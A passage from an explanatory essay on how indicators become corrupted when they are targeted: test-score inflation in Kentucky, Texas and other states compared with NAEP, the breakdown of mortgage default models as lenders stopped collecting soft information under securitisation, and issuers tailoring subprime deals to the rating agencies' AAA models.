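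Fuller and colleagues argue that teaching to the test cannot fully explain this, because Kentucky varied its questions from year to year. But new questions only stop pupils from memorising answers, and teachers can still predict the topics and format. Fuller and colleagues also suggest that lenient pass marks played a part, which could explain a high pass rate but not a rise in the average score. Kentucky teachers surveyed by Koretz, Barron and colleagues for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996) credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge.

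In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and sometimes what they were paid. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein and colleagues compared fourth graders in 1994 with those in 1998. Reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. Most of the NAEP gain was not specific to Texas, because reading scores rose across the country. White fourth graders were the only group to improve more than the national average, by 0.08 standard deviations.

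The results looked better in mathematics. Fourth graders in Texas gained 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain. Gains on the state test were much larger, but they covered 1994 to 1998, so the comparison is looser than the one for reading.

The state reading test also showed black and Hispanic pupils catching up with white pupils, but NAEP did not. Test preparation may explain the difference, since teachers reported more of it in low-scoring schools, which typically have many minority pupils. Such uneven inflation misleads anyone comparing groups, even someone who knows that scores are too high on average. The gap on the state test could also have narrowed without any gaming if many white pupils were already near the top of the scale and their scores had little room to rise.

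Kentucky and Texas were conspicuous cases, so they are a poor guide to what is typical. Ho and Polikoff report two broader comparisons. Jacob (2007) followed four states from 1992 to 2003, and Ho (2007) compared trends in 26 states from 2003 to 2005. They also give figures for New York, where eighth-grade mathematics scores rose sharply in the late 2000s. In the table, gains are in standard deviations, and the last column divides the difference between the two gains by the number of years.

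| Comparison | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP | Gap per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 reading, 1992–94 | 0.75 | none | 0.38 |
| Texas, grade 4 reading, 1994–98 | 0.31–0.49 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.05–0.09 |
| New York, grade 8 mathematics, 2005–09 | over 0.5 | under 0.1 | over 0.1 |
| Jacob, four states, mathematics | 0.09 a year | 0.05 a year | 0.04 |
| Jacob, four states, reading | 0.06 a year | 0.02 a year | 0.04 |
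| Ho, 26 states, 2003–05 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The broader comparisons agree fairly well on a gap of 0.04 or 0.05 a year, which is small in any one year but would add up to 0.4 or 0.5 over a decade. How much of a gain is real also seems to vary. In Jacob's four states, more than half of the gain in mathematics also appeared on NAEP, compared with a third in reading. Kentucky's gap was about eight times as large as the typical one. Its figures cover the first years of a new test, and Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) note that theories of score inflation predict state results will outrun NAEP most in that period.

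Score changes after a state replaces its test support the same conclusion. Fuller and colleagues describe a sawtooth pattern, in which scores climb for several years, drop when a new test arrives and then start climbing again. Pupils do not suddenly lose their knowledge of mathematics when the test changes, so some of the earlier gain must have been specific to the old test. But the drop probably overstates how much scores were inflated, because an unfamiliar test also lowers scores for a while.

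NAEP is not a definitive measure of learning either. According to a commentary in the Nonpartisan Education Review, comparisons like these do not control for differences in content between the two tests. A constant difference would not matter much, since it would affect both years. But suppose a state adds statistics to its curriculum and its test, and teachers teach it well. If NAEP has few questions on statistics, state scores will rise faster because pupils have learned something that NAEP barely tests. Whether the gap counts as inflation therefore depends on what officials claim, since pupils could know more of the state's syllabus without being better at mathematics.

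### Security, coaching and effort

The most determined critic of this research is Richard Phelps. Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, argues that lax test security causes score inflation, whether or not the stakes are high. In 1987 John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor, found that elementary pupils in every state were scoring above the national average on commercial tests. Journalists and researchers named this finding after Lake Wobegon, a fictional town where all the children are above average. School districts bought these tests, gave them without outside supervision and could use the same questions for years.

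Researchers have often cited Cannell's reports as evidence that high stakes inflate scores. Phelps points out that all but one of the tests carried no formal consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. He is right that the reports are poor evidence about legal penalties. But superintendents could advertise the results as their own success, so they had something to gain when scores rose. The British authorities had a similar motive with £M3. The reports suggest that people will inflate a score for publicity alone.

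Phelps also reanalysed Cannell's figures. He measured inflation as the amount by which a state's results exceeded the national midpoint, minus its advantage on NAEP. The average was 10.6 percentage points in states with lax security and 8.9 in states with tight security. It was 11.4 in states with a high-stakes test and 8.2 in states without one. He discounts this second difference because it is not statistically significant, but it is nearly twice the difference he found for security, which is based on only 12 lax states and 6 tight ones. The data are too few to support either side. They are also weak evidence about high-stakes tests, because he measured inflation on the commercial tests, and the high stakes were nearly always attached to a different test in the same state.

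Phelps also argues that coaching barely works. He cites a 1990 review of courses for the SAT, an American university entrance test, which found gains of 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal part and 0.16 on the mathematics part. He calls this "virtually nothing", but 0.09 is as large as the gap Ho found between state tests and NAEP over two years. It is too small to explain Kentucky's results, but a short commercial course is weak evidence of what teachers can achieve by rearranging a whole year of lessons.

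Better security would help prevent cheating, but it would not stop teachers from dropping untested topics, which breaks no rule. The Texas figures cannot separate cheating from this reallocation, because teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, while people with no stake in the result gave NAEP.

Another objection is that pupils have nothing to gain from NAEP, so they may not try very hard, and their scores would then understate what they know. Klein and colleagues reply that low effort should be much the same from year to year, so it would lower every NAEP score without affecting the gains. This reply works unless effort changes, and Ho and Polikoff note that pupils may become more motivated on the state test but not on NAEP. That could happen when a state first attaches consequences to its test, and some of the early gain would then come from greater effort. It is a less convincing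 explanation for scores that keep rising years later.

### What pupils learned

The best recent evidence suggests that many pupils learned more when schools faced consequences for test results, despite score inflation. In a 2011 study, Dee and Jacob compared states where No Child Left Behind introduced such consequences with states that already had them, and found that the act raised elementary mathematics scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They used NAEP scores, so teaching aimed at the state tests is unlikely to explain the gain. The evidence for reading is weaker. Earlier research found that states which published school results without attaching consequences did not see the same gains, so the consequences themselves seem to have mattered.

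Ho and Polikoff conclude that holding schools accountable for scores often improves average achievement, especially in mathematics and the early grades. In 2011, however, the US National Research Council found that the effects on low-stakes tests tended to be small and were close to zero for a number of programmes. Ho and Polikoff attribute the difference partly to newer studies and partly to what counts as small, since they consider even a gain of 0.2 standard deviations worthwhile.

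Tests with consequences for pupils have a poorer record. Phelps cites research from the 1990s in which students did better on separate, no-stakes tests if they lived somewhere with a high-school graduation exam. But the later studies that Ho and Polikoff review found that such exams had no effect on achievement and slightly reduced the number of students who graduated.

The evidence supports Campbell's first law, that using an indicator to make decisions corrupts the indicator, better than his second, that it distorts the process being measured. State scores usually rose by more than NAEP scores, but the pressure seems to have improved some teaching as well as distorting it. A 2016 study by Deming and colleagues found both effects in Texas high schools in the 1990s. Where a school was at risk of a "low performing" label, its students scored higher on the state test, were more likely to finish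 college, and earned more at age 25. In higher-performing schools the effect was negative, which Deming and colleagues attributed to schools moving weak students into categories, such as special education, that were exempt from the test.

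## Credit scores and the information lenders stopped collecting

Like some Texas schools that changed which students counted towards their results, American mortgage lenders changed the group of people behind an indicator without anyone having to falsify it. The indicator is a borrower's credit score, the outcome is default, and the mapping between them is a statistical model fitted to earlier loans. From the late 1990s lenders sold more and more of their riskier mortgages to investors, who judged the loans by the score and a few other recorded facts. By 2006, borrowers were defaulting far more often than earlier borrowers with the same recorded facts. Economists disagree about how much of the increase came from lenders' behaviour and how much from falling house prices.

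### From a score to a predicted default

The standard American credit score is the FICO score. The Fair Isaac Corporation licenses the software to three credit bureaus, which apply it to people's records of borrowing and repayment. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, explain that the score ranks people by their chance of a "negative credit event" in the next two years, anything from one missed payment to bankruptcy. Nearly all scores are between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower chance of such an event. The calculation leaves out income and savings.

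Lenders combine the score with the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. Someone who borrows $180,000 to buy a $200,000 house has a ratio of 90%. A buyer who can make a larger down payment probably has more savings, and the lender loses less if it has to sell the house.

A default model turns these figures into a probability. Rajan and colleagues fitted one to about 268,000 subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2000. (Subprime borrowers are, broadly, people who have recently had trouble with credit.) The model uses the score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and the type of loan to predict the odds of default within two years, meaning the chance of default divided by the chance of no default. For borrowers who had documented their income and assets, an extra 70 points on the score multiplied the odds by about 0.53. A borrower with a 12% chance of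 default would have had about a 7% chance with a score 70 points higher and everything else the same.

All these inputs are hard information, meaning facts a third party can verify. A loan officer can also discover soft information, which an outsider can't check. For example, the applicant may be about to lose their job or have income they can't document, or the appraiser may have overvalued the house. Soft information costs money to collect because somebody has to interview the applicant or go through the file.

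In the 1990s many lenders kept their subprime loans, so they bore the loss if a borrower defaulted. Securitisation means selling loans to investors, usually in large pools. The share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Investors could see the borrower's credit score, the loan-to-value ratio and the interest rate, but they could not confirm a loan officer's opinion of the borrower, so they would not pay extra for it.

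### Why a lender who sells loans stops checking

Rajan and colleagues built a model of a lender who sees an applicant's hard information for free and can pay to learn more. The lender approves applicants with very good hard information and rejects those with very bad hard information without checking further. Checking is worthwhile only for applicants in between.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 applicants in the middle group have the same score, and each wants to borrow $100 for a year. The lender pays nothing for the money it lends and recovers nothing when a borrower defaults.

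| Applicant | Number | Chance of default | Highest interest rate accepted | Lender's average profit on a loan it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30 | 5% | 10% | $4.50 at 10% |
| Middling | 60 | 10% | 15% | $3.50 at 15% |
| Risky | 10 | 25% | Any on offer | −$13.75 at 15% |

Safe applicants refuse to pay more than 10% because other lenders would offer them a better deal. If the lender keeps its loans and checks no one, its best choice is to offer everybody 15%. The safe applicants then leave, and the lender lends to the other 70. About 12% of them default, and the lender makes $72.50.

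Now suppose the lender checks each applicant and can tell the three types apart. It lends to the safe applicants at 10% and the middling ones at 15%, and refuses the risky ones. The default rate is about 8%, and the lender makes $345 before the cost of checking. Checking therefore pays if it costs less than about $2.70 per applicant.

Selling the loans removes this incentive. If investors believe that the lender has refused the risky applicants, they will pay $103.50 for a loan at 15%, because that is what a middling borrower repays on average. If the lender lends to an applicant it knows is risky, it loses $13.75 on average by keeping the loan but gains $3.50 by selling it. In Rajan and colleagues' model, the lender can't choose which loans to keep, and each has the same chance of being sold. With these numbers, the lender profits from lending to people it knows are risky once that chance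 exceeds about 80%.

Investors can work this out too, so they assume that the pool includes risky borrowers and offer only about $101 for each loan. A lender who sells everything gets this price whether or not it has checked the borrower, so it stops paying for checks. Rajan and colleagues prove more generally that lenders collect soft information when they sell a small enough share of their loans, and rely on hard information alone when they sell a large enough share.

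In the example, the default rate among people with the same score has risen from 8% to 12% because risky borrowers have entered the pool and safe ones have left it. Every score is still accurate, but a model fitted while lenders were checking would continue to predict 8%. In the 1990s, an investor who bought a loan also benefited from a loan officer's judgement, and the default model had attributed that benefit to the score and the other recorded facts.

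Like the teachers who moved lesson time to tested topics, lenders put less effort into something valuable because nobody rewarded them for it.

*The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), the published version of Rajan and colleagues' paper, says that lenders choose loans that look good on the variables they report to investors, even when unreported variables suggest a worse borrower. This account differs slightly from the 2009 draft's, since it means lenders may already have the information and ignore it. The difference matters for fixing the problem because investors could demand to see facts that lenders have recorded but not reported, whereas they can't do much with a loan officer's impression. Both versions have the same main finding, that a model from a period when lenders sold few loans later predicts too few defaults. The figures below come from the 2009 draft.

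### Subprime loans from 1997 to 2006

If lenders stopped using soft information, interest rates should depend more closely on the facts investors could see. Rajan and colleagues tested this by calculating how much of the variation in interest rates the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio could explain in each year. The share was 3% in 1997, 14% in 2000 and 50% in 2006. Among borrowers with the same loan-to-value ratio, a 70-point difference in score corresponded to an average difference in interest rate of about 0.3 percentage points in 1997 and almost 0.8 points in 2006.

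Defaults became harder to predict, which is not what should have happened if lenders had come to trust the score because it was becoming more accurate. The spread of interest rates at a given score also narrowed, about three times as fast for scores below 600 as for higher ones. It would have widened if selling loans had given lenders cheaper funds and let them accept riskier borrowers, because they would have charged those borrowers more.

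The next test used the default model fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000 to predict defaults on later loans. In the table, the predicted rate is the actual rate minus the average error that the draft reports.

| Year of loan | Average score | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 611 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 624 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
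| 2003 | 637 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 639 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 639 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 636 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

Average scores rose by 25 points over these years, so an investor who relied on the old model would have thought new loans were safer than those of 2001. The true error for 2006 is probably larger, because the data end in May 2008, before some of that year's loans were two years old.

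Changes in how lenders set interest rates may have added to the default model's error. In the 1990s lenders charged more to applicants they had doubts about, so a high rate carried some of their soft information into the model. As lenders came to base rates more on the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, rates carried less of that information.

The errors were largest where soft information should matter most. For loans made in 2006, a score 70 points lower added about 8 percentage points to the error, and a loan-to-value ratio 10 points higher added about 2. Borrowers who gave little or no documentation of their income are another group for whom a loan officer's judgement should be especially useful. Rajan and colleagues compared them with fully documented borrowers, this time refitting the model each year on all earlier loans. The error for 2006 was 20 points for the first group and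 10 for the second. (Standard & Poor's, a rating agency, raised its own predictions for loans with no documentation only in November 2007.)

But the errors for the two groups were almost the same in 2001 and 2002, when lenders were already selling many more loans than in the 1990s, and a clear difference appeared only in 2003. Fully documented loans also defaulted much more often than predicted, so missing paperwork can explain only part of the problem.

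Rajan and colleagues also ran a placebo test, which repeats a method where the suspected cause is absent. They fitted a model to low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 and used it to predict defaults on loans from 1999. They then added the 1999 loans to the data and predicted defaults on loans from 2000. The errors were just under 1 percentage point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This shows that the method does not always predict too few defaults, but a model that works for a year or two in a calm economy might still fail in a recession for reasons unrelated to securitisation.

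Borrowers may also have raised their scores temporarily before applying for a loan, but this doesn't explain the pattern of the default model's errors. Scores raised this way should have dropped soon afterwards. In a separate set of loans, such drops were more common among people with high scores, whereas the model's errors were largest for people with low scores. The drops were also equally common with and without full documentation.

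All this evidence is weakened because Rajan and colleagues did not know what share of its loans each lender sold. They had only the share for the whole market, which rose over time along with many other things. Comparing lenders who sold most of their loans with lenders who kept them would have been more convincing.

### House prices

The main rival explanation is that house prices fell when very few people expected them to. A borrower who loses their job while prices are rising can usually sell the house and repay the loan. If the house is worth less than the loan, selling it won't cover the debt, so the borrower is much more likely to default.

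Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, divide the growth of foreclosures into two parts:

growth in foreclosures = sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices × change in house prices.

A forecaster could go wrong on either part. To find out which part had failed, Gerardi and colleagues fitted models of the kind the industry used, with only the data up to 2004 that an analyst would have had in 2005. They then supplied the house prices that actually followed. The models forecast a large rise in foreclosures from 2007, even though prices had not fallen while lenders were making most of the subprime loans in the data.

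The forecast depended on whether the analyst tracked loans or homeowners. The industry mostly used records of individual loans, but Gerardi and colleagues also had Massachusetts records that followed each homeowner from purchase to sale or foreclosure. These went back to the late 1980s and so included a period of falling prices. If someone refinanced twice and then defaulted on the third loan, the loan records would show two successes and one failure, while the ownership records would show only a failure. Models based on loan records underestimated the rise in foreclosures, partly because refinancing had made subprime borrowers look safer than they were.

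Gerardi and colleagues also read what analysts were writing at the time. In August 2005, a large investment bank estimated that a typical pool of subprime loans would lose 17% if house prices fell by 5% over the pool's life. The later market price of such securities implied a loss of 18.3%. The analysts understood well what falling prices would do, but they gave this "meltdown" scenario a probability of only 5%. They gave a probability of 50% to a scenario in which prices rose by 5%, and 15% to one in which they rose by 11%.

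Gerardi and colleagues accept that loans became riskier, mainly because buyers borrowed more relative to the value of their homes, and that investors could not see all the extra debt. But they argue that the change in the mix of loans was too small to explain the crisis, because loans from 2006 defaulted more often on average than the riskiest category of loans from 2004. This comparison rules out an explanation based only on the recorded characteristics of the loans. Falling house prices could explain the difference, but lenders could also have stopped checking information that the records left out.

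Gerardi and colleagues consider the securitisation account "intuitively persuasive" but inconsistent with their results, since most of the uncertainty about losses came from house prices and not from the quality of lending. They also concede that their models often predicted too few defaults. Lending standards may have fallen in ways that the data don't show, or the models' estimates of how foreclosures respond to prices may have been wrong. They say no research at the time had distinguished between these two explanations.

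The timing helps distinguish the two accounts. National house prices did not fall below their level of two years earlier until August 2007, so falling prices can't explain the errors for loans made between 2001 and 2004. When Rajan and colleagues added later house prices to their model, the errors for those years barely changed. These errors, of 4 to 8 percentage points, are the best evidence that something other than house prices had changed.

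House prices mattered a lot for the later loans. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, as Rajan and colleagues improved the model.

| Model | Loans from 2005 | Loans from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted on all earlier years | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with later house prices added | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Rajan and colleagues say that about half of the error remains after adjusting for house prices, but they are comparing it with the error left after refitting the model. Compared with the original model's error, a third remains for 2005 and a quarter for 2006.

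The remaining error could overstate or understate the effect of lenders' behaviour. Rajan and colleagues used average prices for whole states, so they would have missed a steeper fall in a particular city, and some of the error may still be due to prices. On the other hand, refitting the model on loans from years when lenders had already become less careful builds part of that change into the new predictions, so the error reflects only the further decline in care.

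The two accounts can both be right. Lenders' behaviour could explain errors of several percentage points, which appeared before the crash and continued through it. Falling prices explain much of why the errors became so large in 2005 and 2006. The effects may also have reinforced each other, since borrowers whom a careful lender would have refused are probably more likely to default when prices fall. Gerardi and colleagues take no position on whether easier lending helped push prices up.

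### The 620 cutoff

Many lenders treated a credit score of 620 as a dividing line. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, so if lenders treat them differently, comparing their default rates should show the effect of that treatment.

Keys and colleagues, including Seru and Vig, who also worked on the study of default models, used this idea to study loans with little documentation in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2008). They argued that loans to borrowers with scores just above 620 were easier to sell, so lenders checked those borrowers less carefully. These loans defaulted more often than loans just below 620, although the borrowers had slightly better scores. This is more direct evidence than a trend over several years because it compares similar borrowers at the same time.

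In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman (2014) accept that defaults jump at 620 but give a different reason. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, advised lenders to look more closely at applicants with scores below 620. Checking an applicant costs money, so even a lender that keeps all its loans might check closely only below some cutoff. Applicants just below 620 who passed the extra checks would then be less likely to default than those just above it who never faced them.

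The disagreement is over whether defaults also jump at a credit score of 620 when the chance of selling the loan does not. Bubb and Kaufman found groups of loans for which this was true, which suggests that lenders used the cutoff at least partly as a rule for making loans. A jump in defaults at 620 is therefore not enough to show that securitisation made lenders careless.

Both sides agree that closer checking reduced defaults among borrowers with almost the same credit score. This supports Rajan and colleagues' claim that soft information was valuable, but it doesn't establish whether lenders stopped collecting it because they could sell their loans.

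### Later loans and present-day scores

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested whether private securitisation of the kind that Rajan and colleagues studied was the only reason that default models failed. If so, the models should have become reliable after such securitisation collapsed around 2008. Kiefer and Mayock used millions of mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, including prime loans and loans that lenders had kept. They fitted a model to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults for each of the other years.

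The errors were often very large. A model fitted to home-purchase loans from 2006 predicted 37% too few defaults for 2007. One fitted to 2007 predicted more than four times the actual number for 2015. Kiefer and Mayock then supplied the models with the actual later values of house prices, interest rates and unemployment. This reduced many of the errors, but a model fitted to 2009 still predicted 42% too many defaults for 2015. They also tried a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, and it usually did worse.

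Kiefer and Mayock conclude that these models are unstable whenever economic conditions change. A credit score reflects what has already happened to a borrower, while default depends partly on what happens next, such as losing a job. This is drift, as described earlier, which can occur even when nobody targets the score. Their finding weakens the placebo test, because the predictions for 1999 and 2000 may have succeeded partly because the economy was steady. But it doesn't show that securitisation was harmless in the years before 2008, since a model can fail for different reasons in different decades.

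Drift can make a model predict too many defaults or too few, and Kiefer and Mayock found both, whereas lenders who stop checking can only make it predict too few. Rajan and colleagues found too few predicted defaults in all six years, including 2003 and 2004, when the economy was growing and house prices were rising. That fits their account better than drift alone, although the years are consecutive, so they are not independent tests.

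In calmer periods, a default model can stay useful for several years. The model Kiefer and Mayock fitted to home-purchase loans from 2012 predicted the number of defaults to within about 20% in each year from 2013 to 2016. Their data end there, so these results don't show how accurately a particular score predicts default today. But they suggest that a lender should not assume a score that corresponded to a 2% default rate a few years ago still does.

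### How much of the score's predictive power survived

Credit scores failed worst at predicting the level of defaults. In Kiefer and Mayock's data, people who took out home-purchase loans in 2004 had an average score of 708, and 3.5% of them defaulted within two years. Those who borrowed in 2007 had nearly the same average score, 705, but 11.8% defaulted within two years. Other things had also changed, including house prices and the size of loans relative to the home's value, but an investor who looked only at the scores would have seen hardly any difference between the two groups.

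Measured in percentage points, the difference in default rates between low and high scorers grew by more than the old model predicted, because the errors were largest at low scores. The slope therefore did not flatten as it did for the coached candidates in the earlier example. This doesn't mean the score had become more informative. If everyone's risk triples, a low scorer's chance of default might rise from 12% to 36% and a high scorer's from 4% to 12%. The gap grows from 8 percentage points to 24, but the low scorer is still three times as likely to default.

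People with higher scores generally still defaulted less often, even on loans from 2006, except around 620, where borrowers just above the line were a worse risk than those just below it. But the default model as a whole became worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones. Rajan and colleagues measured how well its predictions accounted for which borrowers defaulted, using a statistic that is 0% when the predictions are useless. It was 7% for the loans the model was fitted to, about 3% for loans from 2001 and 1% for loans from 2006. Part of this decline was to be expected, because a model nearly always fits its own data best and house prices fell much further in some places than in others.

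The damage therefore depended on how a lender used the score. A lender who turned away the lowest scorers in 2006 would still have avoided many of the worst loans. But if the lender had used the old model to choose borrowers with a predicted default rate of no more than 8%, those loans would have defaulted at several times that rate.

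## Credit ratings and capital rules when the model itself is the target

Most investors who bought securitised mortgages relied on a rating agency's grade instead of running their own default model. The investment banks that assembled the securities could try out the agency's model before applying for the grade. From 2007 large German banks had even more influence over their assessments, because they built the models that set their own capital requirements. In both cases the indicator is a model's estimate of defaults or losses, and the outcome is the defaults or losses that follow. Anyone who gains from a low estimate can look for loans whose risk the model underestimates.

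### How risky loans become AAA bonds

An issuer, usually an investment bank, places thousands of mortgages in a trust and sells bonds, which the trust repays from the borrowers' payments. The bonds come in layers called tranches. When borrowers default, the lowest tranche takes the losses until nothing is left of it, and then the next one up takes them. If the lower tranches make up 20% of a $100 million pool, they protect the top tranche from the first $20 million of losses.

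*MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) reports that 82% of the average subprime deal between 2001 and 2007 was rated AAA, the agencies' highest grade. Issuers wanted AAA tranches to be as large as possible because these bonds paid the lowest interest and sold easily. Many pension funds refused to buy bonds below a minimum rating, and banks and insurers needed less capital to hold highly rated ones.

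To work out how much protection a AAA tranche needs, an agency estimates each loan's chance of default, simulates the pool's losses thousands of times, and sets the protection so that losses rarely exceed it. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings*, describe the version that Standard & Poor's used for pools of corporate loans. By the agency's figures, a AAA-rated company had a 0.14% chance of defaulting within seven years. A AAA tranche backed by seven-year loans therefore had to survive defaults up to a level that the pool had only a 0.14% chance of exceeding in the model. In a typical deal, that level was 41% of the pool.

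This figure depends heavily on correlation, the tendency of borrowers to default together. Until late 2005, Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.30 between companies in the same industry and zero between companies in different industries. It then changed these values to 0.15 and 0.05, which suggests that it was unsure what they should be.

### A AAA tranche with too little protection

In a hypothetical example, an issuer has 100 mortgages of $1 million each. Each has a 10% chance of default, and a default wipes out the whole loan. A rating agency gives a tranche an AAA rating if its model gives the tranche at most a 0.1% chance of any loss.

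The model treats defaults as independent, with 10 borrowers defaulting on average and a 0.08% chance of more than 20 defaults. Protection of $20 million is therefore enough for the issuer to sell $80 million of AAA bonds.

But some of the mortgages are in boom towns. Nine times out of ten, the housing market there stays steady and 8% of borrowers default. One time in ten, it slumps and 28% of them default. Their average chance of default is still 10%, so the model treats them like borrowers in steady towns, where the chance is 10% whatever happens.

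| Pool | Agency's estimate of the chance that the AAA tranche loses money | True chance | Average AAA loss in a slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady towns only | 0.08% | 0.08% | Almost nothing |
| Half steady, half boom | 0.08% | 3.4% | $1 million |
| Boom towns only | 0.08% | 9.6% | $8 million |

An issuer who ignores location might end up with equal amounts of both kinds of loan. The AAA tranche is then about 40 times as likely to lose money as the agency believes, even though nobody has exploited the model. But if boom-town borrowers pay slightly more interest and the issuer knows that the model doesn't distinguish them from other borrowers, the issuer will buy only boom-town loans. The tranche's average loss in a slump then rises from $1 million to $8 million, a tenth of its value. A correct model would have required $39 million of protection for this pool and allowed only $61 million of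 AAA bonds.

The correlation between any two boom-town loans is only 0.04, so a small mistake about correlation can do a lot of damage. The mistake is also hard to notice. Nine times out of ten, about 8 boom-town borrowers default instead of the 10 the model predicts, so the model seems to overestimate defaults until the slump comes.

Issuers had good opportunities to tailor their deals to the rating agencies' models. Standard & Poor's gave them free access to its software for corporate-loan deals. According to Benmelech and Dlugosz, the software's output included the percentage of assets an issuer could remove while keeping the rating. For mortgage deals, Ashcraft and colleagues cite a 2010 press report that New York's attorney general was investigating eight large issuers. The allegations included reverse-engineering the agencies' models, sometimes with help from former agency employees.

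### Three studies of ratings

Benmelech and Dlugosz collected data on 531 pools of corporate loans from 2000 to 2007. The average loan was rated about B+, far below what cautious investors accept, yet 71% of the bonds by value were rated AAA. The deals were also very similar. In half of them, the AAA tranche made up between 68% and 75% of the deal, and 63% of all deals used one of four combinations of ratings.

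Benmelech and Dlugosz suspect that issuers followed a standard template that gave them the highest ratings at the lowest cost. Investors may also have preferred standard deals because they took less time to check, so uniformity alone does not show that anyone exploited an error. Not every issuer designed its deals to only just meet the agency's requirement, either. In the issuers' own simulations, the median AAA tranche could survive defaults on 48.5% of the pool, well above the 41% that the agency typically required.

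Pools of this kind belong to a wider class called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which may hold loans, bonds or tranches of other securities. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses one agency's data on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, including its model results. The model justified AAA ratings for 63.4% of the average deal, but the agency gave them to 75.5%. The agency added the most in the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, where the model justified 42.6% on average and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. It added almost nothing in the top fifth.

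The agencies' additions to the model's results look more like the outcome of bargaining than of issuers simply exploiting the model. An issuer who fills a pool with loans whose risk the model understates already gets a high result, so the agency has no need to add anything. Griffin and Tang describe agencies and issuers discussing a deal's assumptions, and an issuer who disliked the answer could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency.

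Griffin and Tang may overstate the additions. They treat the share of the pool above the required default level as the most the model could justify, which may leave out money the trust recovers from defaulted loans and the spare interest it collects. These can matter a great deal, since the median AAA tranche in Benmelech and Dlugosz's data had only 27% protection but could survive defaults on 48.5% of the pool. If recoveries and spare interest explained the additions, the agency should have added most to the deals whose simulations left the most room. Griffin and Tang checked 408 deals and found the opposite.

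They also found that deals with larger additions later suffered worse downgrades. An extra 10 percentage points of AAA was associated with about 20% to 40% higher odds of a more severe downgrade, depending on what else they controlled for. The agency's model therefore contained useful information that the agency discarded in its final ratings.

Before April 2007, 91% of AAA tranches met only the default standard that the agency published for AA, the next grade down. New deals then began to meet the AAA standard, but the agency kept using the looser one for older deals. The effect on the size of AAA tranches was small, about 2.7 percentage points. This finding is harder to explain as a modelling error, though, because the agency needed no new default data to apply its own published standard.

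Ashcraft and colleagues studied 3,144 deals backed by subprime mortgages and the somewhat safer Alt-A mortgages. Their data covered 12.1 million loans in nearly 90% of such deals from 2001 to 2007. To avoid judging the rating agencies with hindsight, they predicted defaults on the loans in each half-year's deals using a model fitted to data available before those deals.

The ratings contained useful information. Agencies generally demanded more protection for riskier pools, and those pools had more defaults. Risk-adjusted protection rose from 2001 to 2004 and then fell until mid-2007. For subprime deals, the agencies kept unadjusted protection roughly flat while the loans became riskier.

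Among deals from the same year, deals did worse than their ratings implied if they contained many loans with little documentation of the borrower's income, or many that the default model had marked as risky. This pattern held even for deals from the early 2000s and was visible in data available before the crisis. An issuer who knew about it could have profited by choosing such loans, although the study doesn't show that issuers chose them for this reason.

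Investors did little to correct the agencies' mistakes. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011), in *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, compared securities backed by similar loans and found that differences in ratings closely tracked prices but were much less useful for predicting defaults. A higher rating could therefore raise the price of a security that was no safer.

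### Honest error

The agencies could have got many ratings badly wrong even if nobody had tried to exploit their models. Estimating how strongly defaults move together in a housing slump requires records of housing slumps. The loan records that Ashcraft and colleagues used begin in 1992, so they contain no national slump before the crisis. In a later paper, Benmelech and Dlugosz name models that missed economy-wide correlation as one of the main causes of the ratings disaster. Because so many deals had the same structure, one mistake affected them all. Benmelech and Dlugosz also think issuers sometimes shopped around for the best rating, but more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, which limited the opportunity to do so.

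Agency executives defended themselves similarly, saying almost nobody had expected house prices to fall so far. Moody's also said it had raised its loss estimates and the protection it required on subprime deals by about 30% between 2003 and 2006.

Banks' own investments also suggest error. Diamond and Rajan (2008) note in *The Credit Crisis* that banks kept many AAA mortgage securities they could easily have sold. A bank that knew it had fooled the rating agencies should have sold them, so the bankers apparently thought they were good investments. But traders could earn bonuses on the extra interest these securities paid, and might leave before the losses arrived. A bank could therefore hold a bad security even though some of its staff doubted it.

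The AAA tranches of ordinary mortgage securities did better than their reputation suggests. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* reports that they had lost 2.3% on average by 2013, that subprime ones did particularly well, and that the agencies' misrating of AAA securities was "modest". A 2.3% loss is still high for bonds that were supposed to be almost risk-free. But a sound rating allows for a small chance of loss, so one crisis cannot show that the agencies misjudged that chance.

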